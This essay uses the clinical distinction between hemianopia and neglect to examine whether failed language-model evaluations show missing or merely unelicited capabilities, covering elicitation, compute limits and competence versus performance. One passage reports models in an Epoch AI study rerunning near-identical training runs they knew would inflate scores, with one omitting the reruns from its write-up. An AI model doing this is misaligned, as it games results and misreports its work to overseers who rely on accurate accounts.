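# Missing or Unused? Telling Absent Capability from Unattended Capability in Language Model Evaluations

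## Two causes behind the same failed test

After a stroke on the right side of the brain, some patients do not report a finger that an examiner moves on their left. Two disorders can cause this. Hemianopia is loss of sight in half of the visual field from damage to the visual pathway or visual cortex, so the patient cannot see the finger. Neglect is a failure to attend or respond to one side of space that is not due to loss of sight or movement, so the patient may have working sight on that side and still not respond. Testing language models raises a similar difficulty. A model that fails a question may lack something the question requires, or may have it and not use it, and the score is the same in both cases.

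### The finger test and the two disorders

*Contralesional Trunk Rotation Dissociates Real vs. Pseudo-Visual Field Defects* (Nyffeler, Paladini and colleagues, 2017) describes one version of the bedside check, which neurologists call the confrontation method. Patient and examiner sit face to face about 70 centimeters apart, each with one eye covered, and the patient looks steadily at the examiner's open eye. The examiner moves a finger from the edge of view toward the center. The patient reports when the finger first appears, and the examiner compares that point with their own view. Patients with either disorder may stay silent while the finger is on the left, so the examiner learns that something is wrong on that side but often can't tell which disorder is the cause.

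Researchers have used this kind of test to support opposite diagnoses. In *The Effect of Stimulus Duration and Motor Response in Hemispatial Neglect* (2012), a patient who missed more than 30% of the finger movements on the side opposite the brain damage met one criterion for neglect, but the diagnosis also required a second from a line-marking or clock-drawing task. In *Visual neglect in posterior cortical atrophy* (2010), Andrade, Samri, Sarazin and colleagues also wiggled fingers in each half of the visual field, but they defined a complete failure to detect them on one side as hemianopia. A patient who missed every finger movement on the left would have hemianopia by the 2010 rule and meet one of the two criteria for neglect by the 2012 rule.

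Hemianopia results from damage past the optic chiasm, where the nerves from the two eyes meet and partly cross. Beyond that point, each half of the brain handles the opposite half of the scene for both eyes, so a stroke on the right can remove the left half of the view from each eye. *Visual rehabilitation* reports that 20 to 30% of stroke patients have this type of field loss. Patients have trouble reading and finding their way, and most soon realize that something is missing. According to Zebhauser, Vernet and colleagues (2019), in *Visuospatial Neglect*, awareness may be poor at first but improves quickly, and patients begin to turn their eyes and head toward the blind side without instruction. However, *Visual Field Test With Gaze Check Tasks* describes a patient with hemianopia who was unaware of the loss.

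Neglect usually follows a large middle cerebral artery stroke that damages some mix of parietal, temporal and frontal regions involved in directing attention. Li and Malhotra (2015) report in *Spatial neglect* that most studies find it in about half of patients soon after a right-hemisphere stroke. Someone with severe neglect may shave only one side of the face, or repeatedly steer a wheelchair into objects on the neglected side. Many patients do not know that they have a deficit. Zebhauser and colleagues describe patients who leave half of a meal, resume eating when someone turns the plate, and ask, "Did you put more food on my plate?"

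This difference in awareness affects treatment. For field loss, *A Prospective Profile of Visual Field Loss following Stroke* finds that visual search training, or practice in looking for things, improves function most. It builds on what many patients with hemianopia already do. Therapists also encourage patients with neglect to scan to the left, but these patients see no reason to look there, and Li and Malhotra find little persuasive evidence of a lasting effect. They regard prism adaptation as more promising. The patient wears prisms that shift the scene to the right, and at first reaches too far to the right of a target. The error disappears with repeated pointing, and when the prisms come off, the patient points too far to the left, which offsets the original bias. Randomized trials of prism adaptation have given mixed results.

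A single large stroke can cause both disorders, so sometimes both diagnoses are correct. All 20 patients Nyffeler and colleagues examined had a left-sided defect on the finger test, and 10 of them also showed neglect on separate tests. For those 10, the clinician has to ask how much of the failure each disorder explains.

### How a language model takes in a question

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at one time, and it has to hold the question, any accompanying documents and the answer so far. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) gives window sizes of 512 to 4,096 tokens for 2017 to 2021, 100,000 for Anthropic's Claude 2 in July 2023 and 2,000,000 for xAI's Grok 4.20 in February 2026. The user's text in the window is the prompt. A model can also draw on its parameters, which are numbers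 set during training that normally stay fixed while the model answers. A fact can therefore be available from the prompt or from training.

As the model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. At a given token, the model scores each token it can draw on and converts the scores into fractions that add up to one. These fractions are the attention weights, and they determine how much each of those tokens contributes to the next set of activations. The model does this many times in every layer. Despite its name, an attention weight is a coefficient in a sum, not a counterpart of human attention. A sentence can receive large weights and still have little effect on the answer. Here, an "unattended" capability is one the model has but does not use, whatever the weights are.

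The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capabilities as the tasks or functions an AI system can perform and how competently it performs them. A capability evaluation is a systematic attempt to measure these, typically by scoring a model on a set of questions or tasks. Elicitation is any effort to bring out a model's best performance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists common techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025). Testers may write prompts that encourage the model to break a task into steps, generate several answers and keep the best, or supply tools such as a Python interpreter. They may also place the model in a scaffold, which is software that guides it through repeated attempts. Further training can serve the same purpose. There is a lasting dispute over whether some of these techniques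 might add a new ability instead of revealing an existing one.

### Three causes of a wrong answer

A model may answer wrongly because it never received the input it needed, because it did not use an input or ability it had, or because it lacks the ability needed.

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, give a clear case in which the input never reached the model. In a prompt dated August 2026, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with web search, whether Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal. The model ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of the pages and answered yes. That was wrong, because Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. The model had the short snippets that come with search results, but the full text of the pages never entered its context window.

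*Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) includes a test of whether supplying missing input corrects wrong answers. The test covered 1,248 wrong answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini on questions from three benchmarks. In each case, the model had not read all the paragraphs it needed. With the missing paragraphs added, 335 of the answers (about 27%) became correct. The scoring accepted only exact matches, so some of the other 913 may have been right in different words. Even so, the low rate suggests that many of these failures had another cause besides the missing text.

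A model can fail a test because it doesn't use information that is present. Walters and colleagues also wrote prompts that contained the correct fact. One opens with a short list of statements about the footballer Anthony Gordon, the first of which places him at Newcastle United. The prompt then supplies his current Wikipedia page, which names Barcelona, and asks for his club. Given prompts like this, the three models in the experiment sometimes still answered with the outdated club. Because the prompt also contains the wrong answer, the model has to choose between two statements as well as find one, so the example doesn't fully isolate the failure to use available information.

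In a related test from the same work, the researchers asked qwen3-8b, a small model from Alibaba, whether outdated claims about athletes' clubs were accurate. Oddly, it endorsed the old claim in 8 of 49 cases with the correct page in the prompt, but in only 1 of 50 with no evidence at all. The low figure doesn't show that the model knew about the transfers, because it could also reply that it was unable to verify the claim. Still, overlooking the page doesn't fully explain the eight errors, since the model rarely endorsed the old claim when it had no page to read.

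The unused item may also be something the model learned in training. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model can fail to answer Oasis, yet correctly name the Boardwalk when asked where Oasis played its first gig. The fact is in the model's parameters, but the first wording does not elicit it. A model that had never learned the fact would also get the first question wrong, so an accuracy score cannot distinguish the two cases.

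Absent ability is the hardest cause to establish because the evidence for it consists of failures. Some failures by small models may be examples. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) classifies 2,588 failures by four models on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. In all of its failures, the smallest model, with 360 million parameters, produced text unrelated to the passage. We would expect this from a model that cannot extract an answer from a passage, but also from one that ignored the passage for some other reason. Among the failures of the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, 24% were refusals or hedged replies, and a model that declines to answer may well be able to answer.

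A capability is missing if the model does not show it under any fair condition that doesn't teach the capability or give away the answer. A capability is unattended if the model has it, along with the input it needs, but does not use it unless something prompts it to. If the model failed because it never received the input, the evaluator cannot classify the failure as either kind until they supply the input and test again.

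The right label also depends on the capability in question. Luna can open pages, since it opened at least one in 46% of its episodes with live web search. The PayPal failure doesn't show whether Luna can extract a name from a company's website, because Luna never had the text. If the evaluator is testing whether Luna can check a claim online, the same transcript shows that Luna did not take an available action.

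### Where the comparison is already strained

A patient with visual neglect does not respond to something in front of them, such as a finger. Evaluators ask whether a model responds to its input, but they also ask whether it has skills or knowledge that are not in the input, such as the ability to find a flaw in a program or knowledge of where Oasis first played.

Two forms of neurological neglect are closer analogies. In motor neglect, as Zebhauser and colleagues explain, a patient hardly uses the limbs on one side, although the pathways that control movement are intact and the patient can move those limbs normally when asked. That resembles an unused skill. In representational neglect, the omission affects memory. Bisiach and Luzzatti asked patients from Milan to imagine standing at one end of the Piazza del Duomo and describe it. The patients named the features on their right. When they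 imagined standing at the opposite end, they again named the features on their right, which they had just left out. They remembered both sides of the square, but which side they could report depended on where they imagined standing. The Boardwalk question is somewhat similar, since the direction of the question determines whether it elicits the fact. But the patients' omissions affect one side of the body or of a scene, whereas a language model's skills and facts have no sides because it has no fixed visual field.

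Hemianopia is also an imperfect analogy for a missing capability. A patient with hemianopia can see the finger by turning toward it, much as a model can get a page's text by opening the page. In that respect, hemianopia is closer to input that never arrived than to an ability that is absent everywhere. Like a missing capability, though, it does not improve with encouragement alone. A reminder to attend to the left can help a patient with neglect for a while, but it does not restore sight to a patient with hemianopia whose eyes stay fixed ahead.

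### What depends on the difference

An unattended capability can appear after an evaluation ends, when someone finds a better prompt or adds a tool. This worries governments most when the capability is dangerous. AISI warns that weak elicitation may cause testers to underestimate what skilled or malicious users could get from a model. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

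A tight limit on computation can also hide a capability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) shows that raising an AI agent's limit changes which tasks it can solve. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* describes an example from that work, a cyberattack exercise called "The Last Ones" that takes a human expert about 20 hours. No model solved it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who set the limit at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could do the task with more.

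Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, argue that a claim about a model's capability is only a claim about one test configuration unless it explains how the testers elicited that capability. Among the full-text articles they examined on reasoning models, which can work through intermediate steps before they answer, only 21% stated whether the testers had switched reasoning on. Readers of the other 79% cannot tell whether a reported failure occurred even after the testers took this obvious step to prevent it.

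The right fix for a failed test depends on its cause. If a model never stored a fact, Calderon and colleagues recommend changes to the initial training, such as a larger model or broader data. If the model stored the fact but does not produce it, they suggest later training that improves its use of existing knowledge, and letting it reason before it answers. A team that mistakes an unattended capability for a missing one may pay for a larger model when a change of prompt would have been enough. A team that makes the opposite mistake may keep rewriting prompts for a capability the model lacks.

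## How clinicians separate lost vision from unused vision

During the bedside finger test, the patient's eyes, head and body all face the same way, so a finger on the left of the patient's view is also to the left of the head and body. A patient with either disorder may miss it. To find the cause, the clinician has to change something that should affect only one of the disorders. They can turn the patient's body, remove anything on the right that competes for attention, or direct the patient's attention to the left. They can also watch where the patient looks, or check whether a shape the patient overlooks on the left still influences their behavior.

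### Turning the body while the eyes stay still

Kooistra and Heilman (1989), in *Hemispatial visual inattention masquerading as hemianopia*, described a woman with damage to the right thalamus and to the temporal and occipital lobes. Her left visual field was defective when she looked straight ahead or to the left, but the defect abated when she looked to the right. The visual field moves with the eyes, so blindness from hemianopia would have remained wherever she looked. When she looked to the right, the image of an object slightly to the left of her gaze still fell on the same half of each retina, but the object was now on the right side of her head and body. Because her defect depended on where she was looking, Kooistra and Heilman suggested that she was inattentive to the left rather than blind there.

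The boundaries of hemianopia and neglect lie in different reference frames, or coordinate systems. The edge of a hemianopia is fixed on the retina, while the edge of neglect often depends on the head and, more importantly, on the midline of the trunk. Looking to the right turns the retina relative to both, but this is impractical in perimetry, the standard way to map the visual field, because the patient must keep looking at the center of a curved screen while reporting lights that appear elsewhere. Nyffeler and colleagues therefore kept the head and eyes still and turned the trunk.

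The 20 patients all had strokes in the right hemisphere. Each did perimetry with the left eye, once with the trunk straight and once with it turned 30 degrees to the left, in an order that varied between patients. The examiner watched through a telescope to make sure that the patient's gaze stayed on the center. Suppose a light appears 20 degrees to the left of the center. With the trunk straight, the light is 20 degrees to the left of the trunk's midline. With the trunk turned, the same light is 10 degrees to the right of the midline, but it still falls on the same place on the retina. A patient with neglect may now respond to the light, but a patient with hemianopia should still miss it.

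On the left, the 10 patients with neglect responded to lights out to an average of 22 degrees with the trunk straight and 47 degrees with it turned. All 10 improved. The 10 patients without neglect averaged 42 degrees in both positions, so it is unlikely that the turn simply made people more alert or more willing to report a light. However, Nyffeler and colleagues do not say whether the examiner, who moves the light by hand in this type of perimetry, knew which patients had neglect.

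Healthy people respond out to about 75 degrees, so 47 degrees is still far below normal. Nyffeler and colleagues assume that turning the trunk eliminated the effect of neglect, leaving only true field loss. In some patients, apparent blindness in the whole left half of the field shrank to quadrantanopia, the loss of one quarter. But the average gain was 25 degrees, close to the 30-degree turn. If the boundary of neglect moved with the trunk, some neglect could remain farther out, and field loss might not account for all of the missing 28 degrees. A larger turn might settle this, since any further gain would mean that some neglect had remained.

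Some of the evidence doesn't depend on what patients report. Nyffeler and colleagues cite recordings from four patients with neglect, in whom the brain's electrical response to an image took longer when the image was on the left. When the patients' trunks were turned to the left, the response took a similar time for images on either side.

Trunk rotation can't reveal every kind of neglect. Some patients miss the left side of individual objects, wherever those objects are relative to the body. Turning the trunk should not help these patients, so a visual field that stays the same size after the turn does not prove hemianopia.

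### One object or two

Many patients with neglect can respond to an object on the left if nothing else is in view, but miss it when another object appears on the right. Neurologists call this extinction. Hemianopia does not cause this difference, because a patient whose eyes stay still cannot see an object in the blind half of the field, whether or not another object is present.

Karnath and Hartje (1987), in *Residual information processing in the neglected visual half-field*, tested a patient with neglect who did not have hemianopia. The patient could name every item that appeared alone, on either side. When items appeared on both sides at once, the patient named only about half of those on the left. A blind area could not explain these errors, because the left-hand items fell in the same half of the field in both conditions. The patient also judged without error whether the items on the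 two sides were the same or different, so some information about the left item must have been available even when the patient could not name it.

An examiner who moves one finger at a time could therefore find nothing wrong with such a patient. Other patients are drawn so strongly to the right that their gaze keeps returning to the same objects there, and they may fail the test even with one finger. Nyffeler and colleagues describe other clinicians' proposal to seat these patients with their right side close to a wall, which forces attention toward the left. The wall should make no difference to a blind area, so if the patient then reports more fingers on the left, competition from the right explains at least part of the original failure.

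### Directing the patient to the left

Clinicians can also direct the patient's attention to the left without changing anything on the right. The usual task is line bisection, in which the patient marks the middle of a horizontal line. Patients with neglect tend to mark it too far to the right, as if the line were shorter on the left.

In a 1983 experiment, Riddoch and Humphreys put letters at the ends of the line for five patients who had both neglect and hemianopia. According to *The end of the line* (McIntosh, 2017), a letter at the left end had little effect unless the patients had to report it, in which case their errors became much smaller. Riddoch and Humphreys inferred that neglect impairs the automatic movement of attention to the left but largely spares deliberate movement. That would explain why some patients can look left when asked but rarely do so on their own.

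McIntosh repeated the exercise with 12 patients and measured how much each end of the line affected their marks. He varied the position of the two ends separately and fitted the equation

*P* = *aL* + *bR* + *k*,

where *P* is the position of the mark, *L* and *R* are the positions of the left and right ends, and *k* is a constant. The weights *a* and *b* show how far the mark moves when one end moves and the other stays put. Someone who always finds the true middle has a weight of 0.5 for each end, because moving one end by 40 millimeters moves the middle by 20. A patient who ignores the left end and marks a fixed distance from the right end has weights of 0 and 1. Before any cueing, the right end had the larger weight in all 12 patients.

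In the cued version, patients named a letter at one end of the line before marking it. Naming a letter on the left increased the weight of the left end and reduced the weight of the right. McIntosh takes this as evidence that the two ends compete for limited attention. If so, a cue on the left works partly by drawing attention away from the right, and cueing and removing competition may be two ways to produce the same change.

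If a cue helps, inattention contributed to the error, but the patient's sight may still be impaired. The cue helped all five patients in the 1983 experiment even though they had hemianopia. Patients can usually move their eyes during a line-bisection task, so someone who is blind on the left can still see the left end by looking at it. The examiner has to keep the patient's gaze still to measure the remaining visual field.

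A failed cue is harder to interpret. Karnath and Hartje also cued their patient to the left-hand items when items appeared on both sides, and the patient did no better. But the patient could name everything on the left when it appeared alone, so the failed cue did not prove blindness on that side (hemianopia). *When a cue is not a cue?* (Halligan, Donegan and Marshall, 1992) describes how intractable neglect can be.

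The clinician may have chosen the wrong kind of cue. Riddoch, Humphreys and colleagues (1995), in *Cueing in a Case of Neglect*, studied a patient who neglected the left side of single objects but neglected the right when acting on several separate objects. Visual cues reduced only the neglect within objects, and cues involving movement reduced only the neglect between them. A clinician who had tried only one kind of cue would have reached the wrong conclusion about one of the patient's two forms of neglect.

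Patients also differ in which cues help them. A picture of a face looking left, or an arrow pointing left, helps some people with neglect but not others. In *Measuring Gaze and Arrow Cuing Effects With a Short Test*, Narison, de Montalembert and colleagues (2021) set out to develop a quick way to identify those who benefit. A cue may also attract attention to the wrong place. In *Distorted gaze direction input to attentional priority map in spatial neglect*, which used the position of a finger as the cue, healthy people and control patients responded fastest to targets at the cued location, while patients with neglect usually responded fastest to targets farther to the right. A clinician who tested only the cued location could underestimate the cue's effect.

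### Who searches the affected side

The tests so far depend on something the clinician does, whereas eye movements show how patients search on their own. We would expect patients who know that part of their view is missing to look toward that side more often, and patients with neglect to look toward it less often.

Behrmann, Watt and colleagues (1997), in *Impaired Visual Search in Patients with Unilateral Neglect*, asked people to find every letter A on a large board, with no time limit. The board had 20 As, five in each of four vertical bands, among 64 other letters. A coil in a contact lens recorded where the right eye pointed. Nine participants had neglect, four had left hemianopia without neglect, and nine were healthy.

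Patients with hemianopia found 18 of the 20 letters on average, about the same as the healthy group. They spent more time than the other groups looking at the band at the far left, and sometimes looked past the edge of the board. Patients with neglect found 13.6 letters. They looked less at the left and more at the right, with a gradual change across the board and no sharp break at the middle. Healthy people and patients with hemianopia looked first at the upper left, 11 to 12 degrees from the center, while patients with neglect looked first slightly to the right of center.

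All nine patients with neglect also had some field loss. They searched the left less than healthy people do, although they could look left when the experimenter told them to. If missing vision alone determined how people search, they too would have searched the left more than healthy people do. On this task, the effect of neglect outweighed any tendency to compensate for lost sight.

Most of the same patients took part in a line-bisection task, reported in *Ocular search during line bisection* (Barton, Behrmann and Black, 1998). On the longer line, patients with left hemianopia placed their marks an average of 2.8 degrees too far to the left, and patients with neglect 6.3 degrees too far to the right. Patients with hemianopia often looked at the left end of the line, which they could not see while looking at the middle. Patients with neglect showed no such tendency. One of them did search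 toward the left, but then marked the line as if they had not. Looking at something and using it are separate steps, so a record of eye movements can miss a failure to use what was looked at.

The direction of search is a less reliable sign in people with mild neglect, who may have learned to compensate. Walle, Nordvik and colleagues (2018), in *Unilateral neglect post stroke*, recorded the eye movements of 13 patients with neglect as they tracked moving objects on a screen. Patients with severe neglect looked more to the right, but those with milder neglect looked more to the left, as we would expect in hemianopia.

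The other group is people whose hemianopia is recent. The leftward error that Barton and colleagues found is typical of long-standing hemianopia. *Line bisection in homonymous visual field defects* (Kerkhoff and Schenk, 2011) notes that researchers have found the opposite error soon after the damage, probably because these patients do not yet know about their blind area. They might therefore appear to have neglect just when clinicians are trying to diagnose them. Some researchers attribute the usual leftward error to the field loss itself or to the patient's efforts to compensate, and others attribute it to additional damage in nearby visual areas.

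### An illusion on the side the patient ignores

The Brentano illusion test is a version of line bisection used to check for lost sight in patients who already have neglect. Arrow-like wings divide a line into two halves of equal length. Outward-pointing wings make one half look longer, and inward-pointing wings make the other look shorter. A healthy person trying to mark the middle goes too far toward the half that looks longer.

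Patients who have neglect but a full visual field are also susceptible to this illusion on both sides. Their visual system processes the wings on the left even though they attend poorly to that side. Patients who have also lost the left field do not show the effect when the half that looks longer is on the left. The test is unusual because it measures the effect of something the patient may not report. Experiments with priming and with drawings of a burning house use the same idea.

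All of these patients tend to mark lines too far to the right, so the scoring removes that bias. The examiner takes the average mark on plain lines as a baseline, measures how far each version of the illusion moves the mark from it, and adds the two shifts, counting leftward shifts as negative. Suppose the illusion moves a patient's mark 8 millimeters to the left in one version and 8 to the right in the other. The sum is zero, which suggests no field loss. If the left-hand illusion has no effect and the right-hand one still moves the mark by 8 millimeters, the sum is 8. That is just above the cutoff of 7.8 for the shorter of the two line lengths, which suggests that the patient has lost vision on the left.

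De Luca, Baroncini and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity and Specificity of the Brentano Illusion Test*, compared the illusion test with automated perimetry in 64 patients with right-hemisphere strokes. The examiners who gave and scored the illusion test did not know the perimetry results. Of the 45 patients with neglect, 23 had field loss on perimetry. The illusion test detected 18 of those 23, a sensitivity of 78.3%, and was correctly negative in 20 of the 22 without field loss, a specificity of 90.9%. It detected 16 of the 18 cases of hemianopia but only 2 of the 5 cases of quadrantanopia. The other 19 patients had neither neglect nor field loss, and all of them tested negative.

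The paper test takes about 5 minutes, compared with 20 to 30 for perimetry, so it could help a hospital decide which patients to send for a full examination. But De Luca and colleagues had to exclude 11 people because perimetry was impossible or unreliable, so they couldn't measure the test's accuracy in patients like these, for whom a quick paper test would be especially useful.

The comparison also assumes that perimetry is accurate. Nyffeler and colleagues showed that neglect can make a visual field look much smaller than it is on the kind of perimetry they used. Some of the 23 patients may therefore have had less field loss than their results suggested, and the illusion test could have been right in a case counted as a miss. The specificity has firmer support than the sensitivity because it is calculated from the 22 patients with full fields, and a patient who consistently responds to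 lights on the left must be able to see them.

### When the answer is both

De Luca and colleagues cite studies in which 34 to 87% of patients with neglect also had field loss, and they found it in 51% of their own group. In *Test-Retest-Reliability of Video-Oculography During Free Visual Exploration in Right-Hemispheric Stroke Patients*, 9 of 23 patients with neglect (39%) had incomplete hemianopia or quadrantanopia. The disorders occur together because a stroke that causes neglect can extend into the occipital lobe or into the nerve fibers beneath the cortex that carry visual signals.

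The range is probably wide because the patients and tests differed. Perimetry may raise the figure by recording some neglect as lost sight, while ordinary hospital practice may lower it because field loss can go undiagnosed for three to six months after a stroke.

These figures affect how far a test result can be trusted. De Luca and colleagues assume that half of patients with neglect have field loss, and calculate that a patient whom the Brentano test clears has an 80.7% chance of having none. With the same sensitivity and specificity, that chance would be 89% if the true share were 34%, but only about 38% if it were 87%.

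Trunk rotation is useful when a patient may have both neglect and hemianopia because it shows how much the visual field grows as well as whether it grows. A patient whose field grows from 22 to 47 degrees has at least 25 degrees of apparent loss that is not blindness, and may well have some blindness too. Detecting neglect does not rule out hemianopia, so patients who improve when they turn still need an examination for lost sight.

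### The design behind the tests

In the best of these studies, researchers make a change that should reduce one deficit but not the other, and they test it on people with and without the deficit it should reduce. They use separate evidence to assign people to groups. Nyffeler and colleagues, for example, diagnosed neglect with paper tests that did not involve trunk rotation. If they had diagnosed it from the improvement itself, their finding that patients with neglect improved would have been true by definition.

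The separate evidence also has weaknesses. According to *Validation of the Keen Eye computer-based method for diagnosing visual neglect*, more than 90 tests for neglect exist, most of them lack adequate validity or reliability, and line bisection may miss up to 40% of cases. In the trunk-rotation study, line bisection missed 5 of the 10 patients with neglect. Those five qualified only because they failed a task of crossing out shapes on a page.

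Halligan and Marshall (1992), in *Left visuospatial neglect*, gave six patients both kinds of task. One patient failed only line bisection and another failed only the crossing-out task. This double dissociation, a pair of cases with opposite patterns, led Halligan and Marshall to question whether neglect is a single disorder. Performance can also vary a good deal between occasions. Zebhauser and colleagues advise clinicians to use several tests, because a normal score on one does not exclude neglect.

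These tests are also more informative when the patient's performance changes than when it doesn't. If a patient sees more after turning the trunk, or names more items once the right side is empty, blindness cannot be the whole explanation. If nothing changes, the patient may have hemianopia, may have a form of neglect with a different reference frame, or may need another kind of cue. The clinician then needs positive evidence of lost sight, such as damage to the visual pathway on a brain scan or an illusion that works on only one side. Evaluators who adapt this design to language models will likewise need positive evidence that a capability is absent.

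## Three views of what a failed evaluation shows

When a language model keeps failing a task, it can be unclear whether the model lacks the capability or isn't using it, just as it can be unclear to a clinician whose cues have not helped a patient. Evaluators disagree about what such failures show. Some consider a failure weak evidence that the capability is missing until testers have made a serious effort to elicit it. Others judge a model by what it does reliably without expert help, so they consider repeated failure an important finding in itself. A third group, mostly philosophers and cognitive scientists, doubts that categories developed for human minds fit the ways models fail.

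### Weak evidence until testers have tried hard

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance on a simple test and its performance when testers do their best to bring out what it can do. Gringras and Salahshoor review what three organizations have found about it. Apollo Research, a safety lab, observed that models often fail when given a bare question without tools or a scaffold, but succeed with better elicitation. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, found that on certain tasks, changing the elicitation method made much more difference than changing the model version. AISI treats a benchmark result as a snapshot that should be read as part of a trend across models and elicitation methods.

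Of these findings, METR's supports the argument best. If new prompts and tools can matter more than a new version of the model, a failure with one set of prompts and tools is poor evidence about the model, and even poorer evidence about AI in general. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts they audited state their conclusions about "AI" as a category.

Gringras and Salahshoor also show how small shortcomings in a test could combine into a large loss of performance. Suppose nine features of the test, such as the prompt, the tools and the reasoning setting, are each slightly worse than they could be, and each alone would leave the model with 90% of its best performance. If the effects are independent, they multiply, and the model keeps 0.9⁹, or about 39%. At 95% each, it keeps 63%. In an example based partly on published scores, it keeps only about 12%. Gringras and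 Salahshoor warn that the real effects are not independent, since a strength in one feature can make up for a weakness in another. Four of the factors in the 12% example also involve a switch to an older or weaker model, so elicitation does not account for the whole loss.

None of this shows that a given failure would disappear with more effort. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun the studies they audited, and they caution that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." Their argument justifies suspending judgment about a model that failed a weak test, but not assuming that the model would pass a strong one.

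Jacob Pfau gives another reason to discount failures, especially odd ones. In *A null hypothesis for explaining LLM pathologies*, he points out that nearly everyone who wrote a model's training text could see well, use tools and remember earlier conversations. The model therefore acts by default as if it could too, and may insist on a plainly wrong description of an image. Pfau compares this to color blindness, which people can go years without noticing until they take a test designed to reveal it. He expects developers to correct such errors one domain at a time, through targeted training and testing. Until then, he considers silly failures very weak evidence against the whole approach behind language models.

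But a person who learns that they are color-blind still can't tell the colors apart. A model with poor vision might likewise learn to doubt its own descriptions, and make fewer confident errors, without seeing any better. It could then compensate, as a patient aware of a hemianopia can, perhaps by using a tool to inspect the image, but the original limitation would be real. Pfau's explanation is a good reason not to read too much into a strange error, but it doesn't imply that the model had the capability all along.

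### What a model does reliably and unaided

Someone who wants to hand a job to a model needs to know what it will do without an expert to find the right prompt. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an attempt by the research group Epoch AI to measure this. Epoch asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a post-training technique, a way of improving a language model after its initial training. It compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

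On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline. It also slowed training, and when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15%. That gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to make a useless method look good, and transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate their scores. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up.

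Epoch could use newer models to check whether the earlier ones had needed only the key idea, because the newer models' training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several experiments went badly. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but the model still failed to match the published result. Owen and Bye conclude that models have trouble both finding ideas and carrying them out.

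A defender of stronger elicitation could object that a large computing budget allows more experiments but does not improve the prompt or the scaffold. The study also used only one human invention as its standard, and a different one might have suited the models better. These are fair objections to a claim that the models could never do the task. Owen and Bye make the narrower claim that AI is far from automating AI research now, and they say that progress has been exceptionally fast. A hidden ability that depends on an expert's cue does little to weaken that claim, because research that needs an expert's cue each time is not automated.

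People who judge models this way often worry that benchmark scores are too high, whereas people concerned with elicitation worry that they are too low. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes a similar complaint about tests of AI research. Hong and colleagues instead gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, had them gather the context themselves, and graded the results as they would a person's work. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The following month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models, including the two with the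 highest scores on Epoch's own index of capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Whether human categories fit

Machines that do as well as people on many tasks can still fail in ways that people never do. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks when such failures reflect a deep difference in ability and when they are superficial. He uses cognitive science's distinction between competence, which is an underlying capacity, and performance, which is how that capacity shows itself on a particular occasion. A student who knows the material but panics in the exam has the competence but performs badly.

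Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt the distinction so that it doesn't depend on a human notion of knowledge. They define performance as how closely a system's behavior matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers readily question whether a model's success shows competence, but rarely whether its failure shows a lack of it. In their view, a model can fail for at least three reasons that have little to do with the competence being tested.

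A model may fail an evaluation because the task makes an extra demand. To test a model's sensitivity to grammar, a tester can ask which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied," and require the answer 1 or 2. The tester can instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Hu and Frank found that comparing probabilities often gave better results. The direct question requires an explicit judgment about grammar, which is a separate skill from following the rules. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example with false-belief tests, which check whether someone can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. A model that can't answer in the required format may still assign more probability to the right answer.

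A model can also fail because it is given too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model, Huginn-0125, that can repeat an internal processing step as many times as the tester chooses. It had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few steps, the model ranked "jars" higher, but after more steps on the same prompt, it ranked the correct answer, "glow sticks," higher.

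In the last view, a model can fail because two mechanisms inside it interfere with each other. Researchers trained small networks to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. A network could learn a general method while answers it had memorized earlier still hurt its performance on new problems. Its scores improved once further training removed the memorized answers.

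Millière and Rathkopf do not discuss hemianopia or neglect, but their examples are hard to sort into missing and unattended capabilities. Huginn-0125 failed because it stopped too early, not because it overlooked anything in the sentence. The network that could do modular addition had the right method, but a prompt drawing attention to it might not have helped. Its failure is a little like extinction, except that a clinician can take away the competing object, while a tester can't remove a memorized answer by editing the question.

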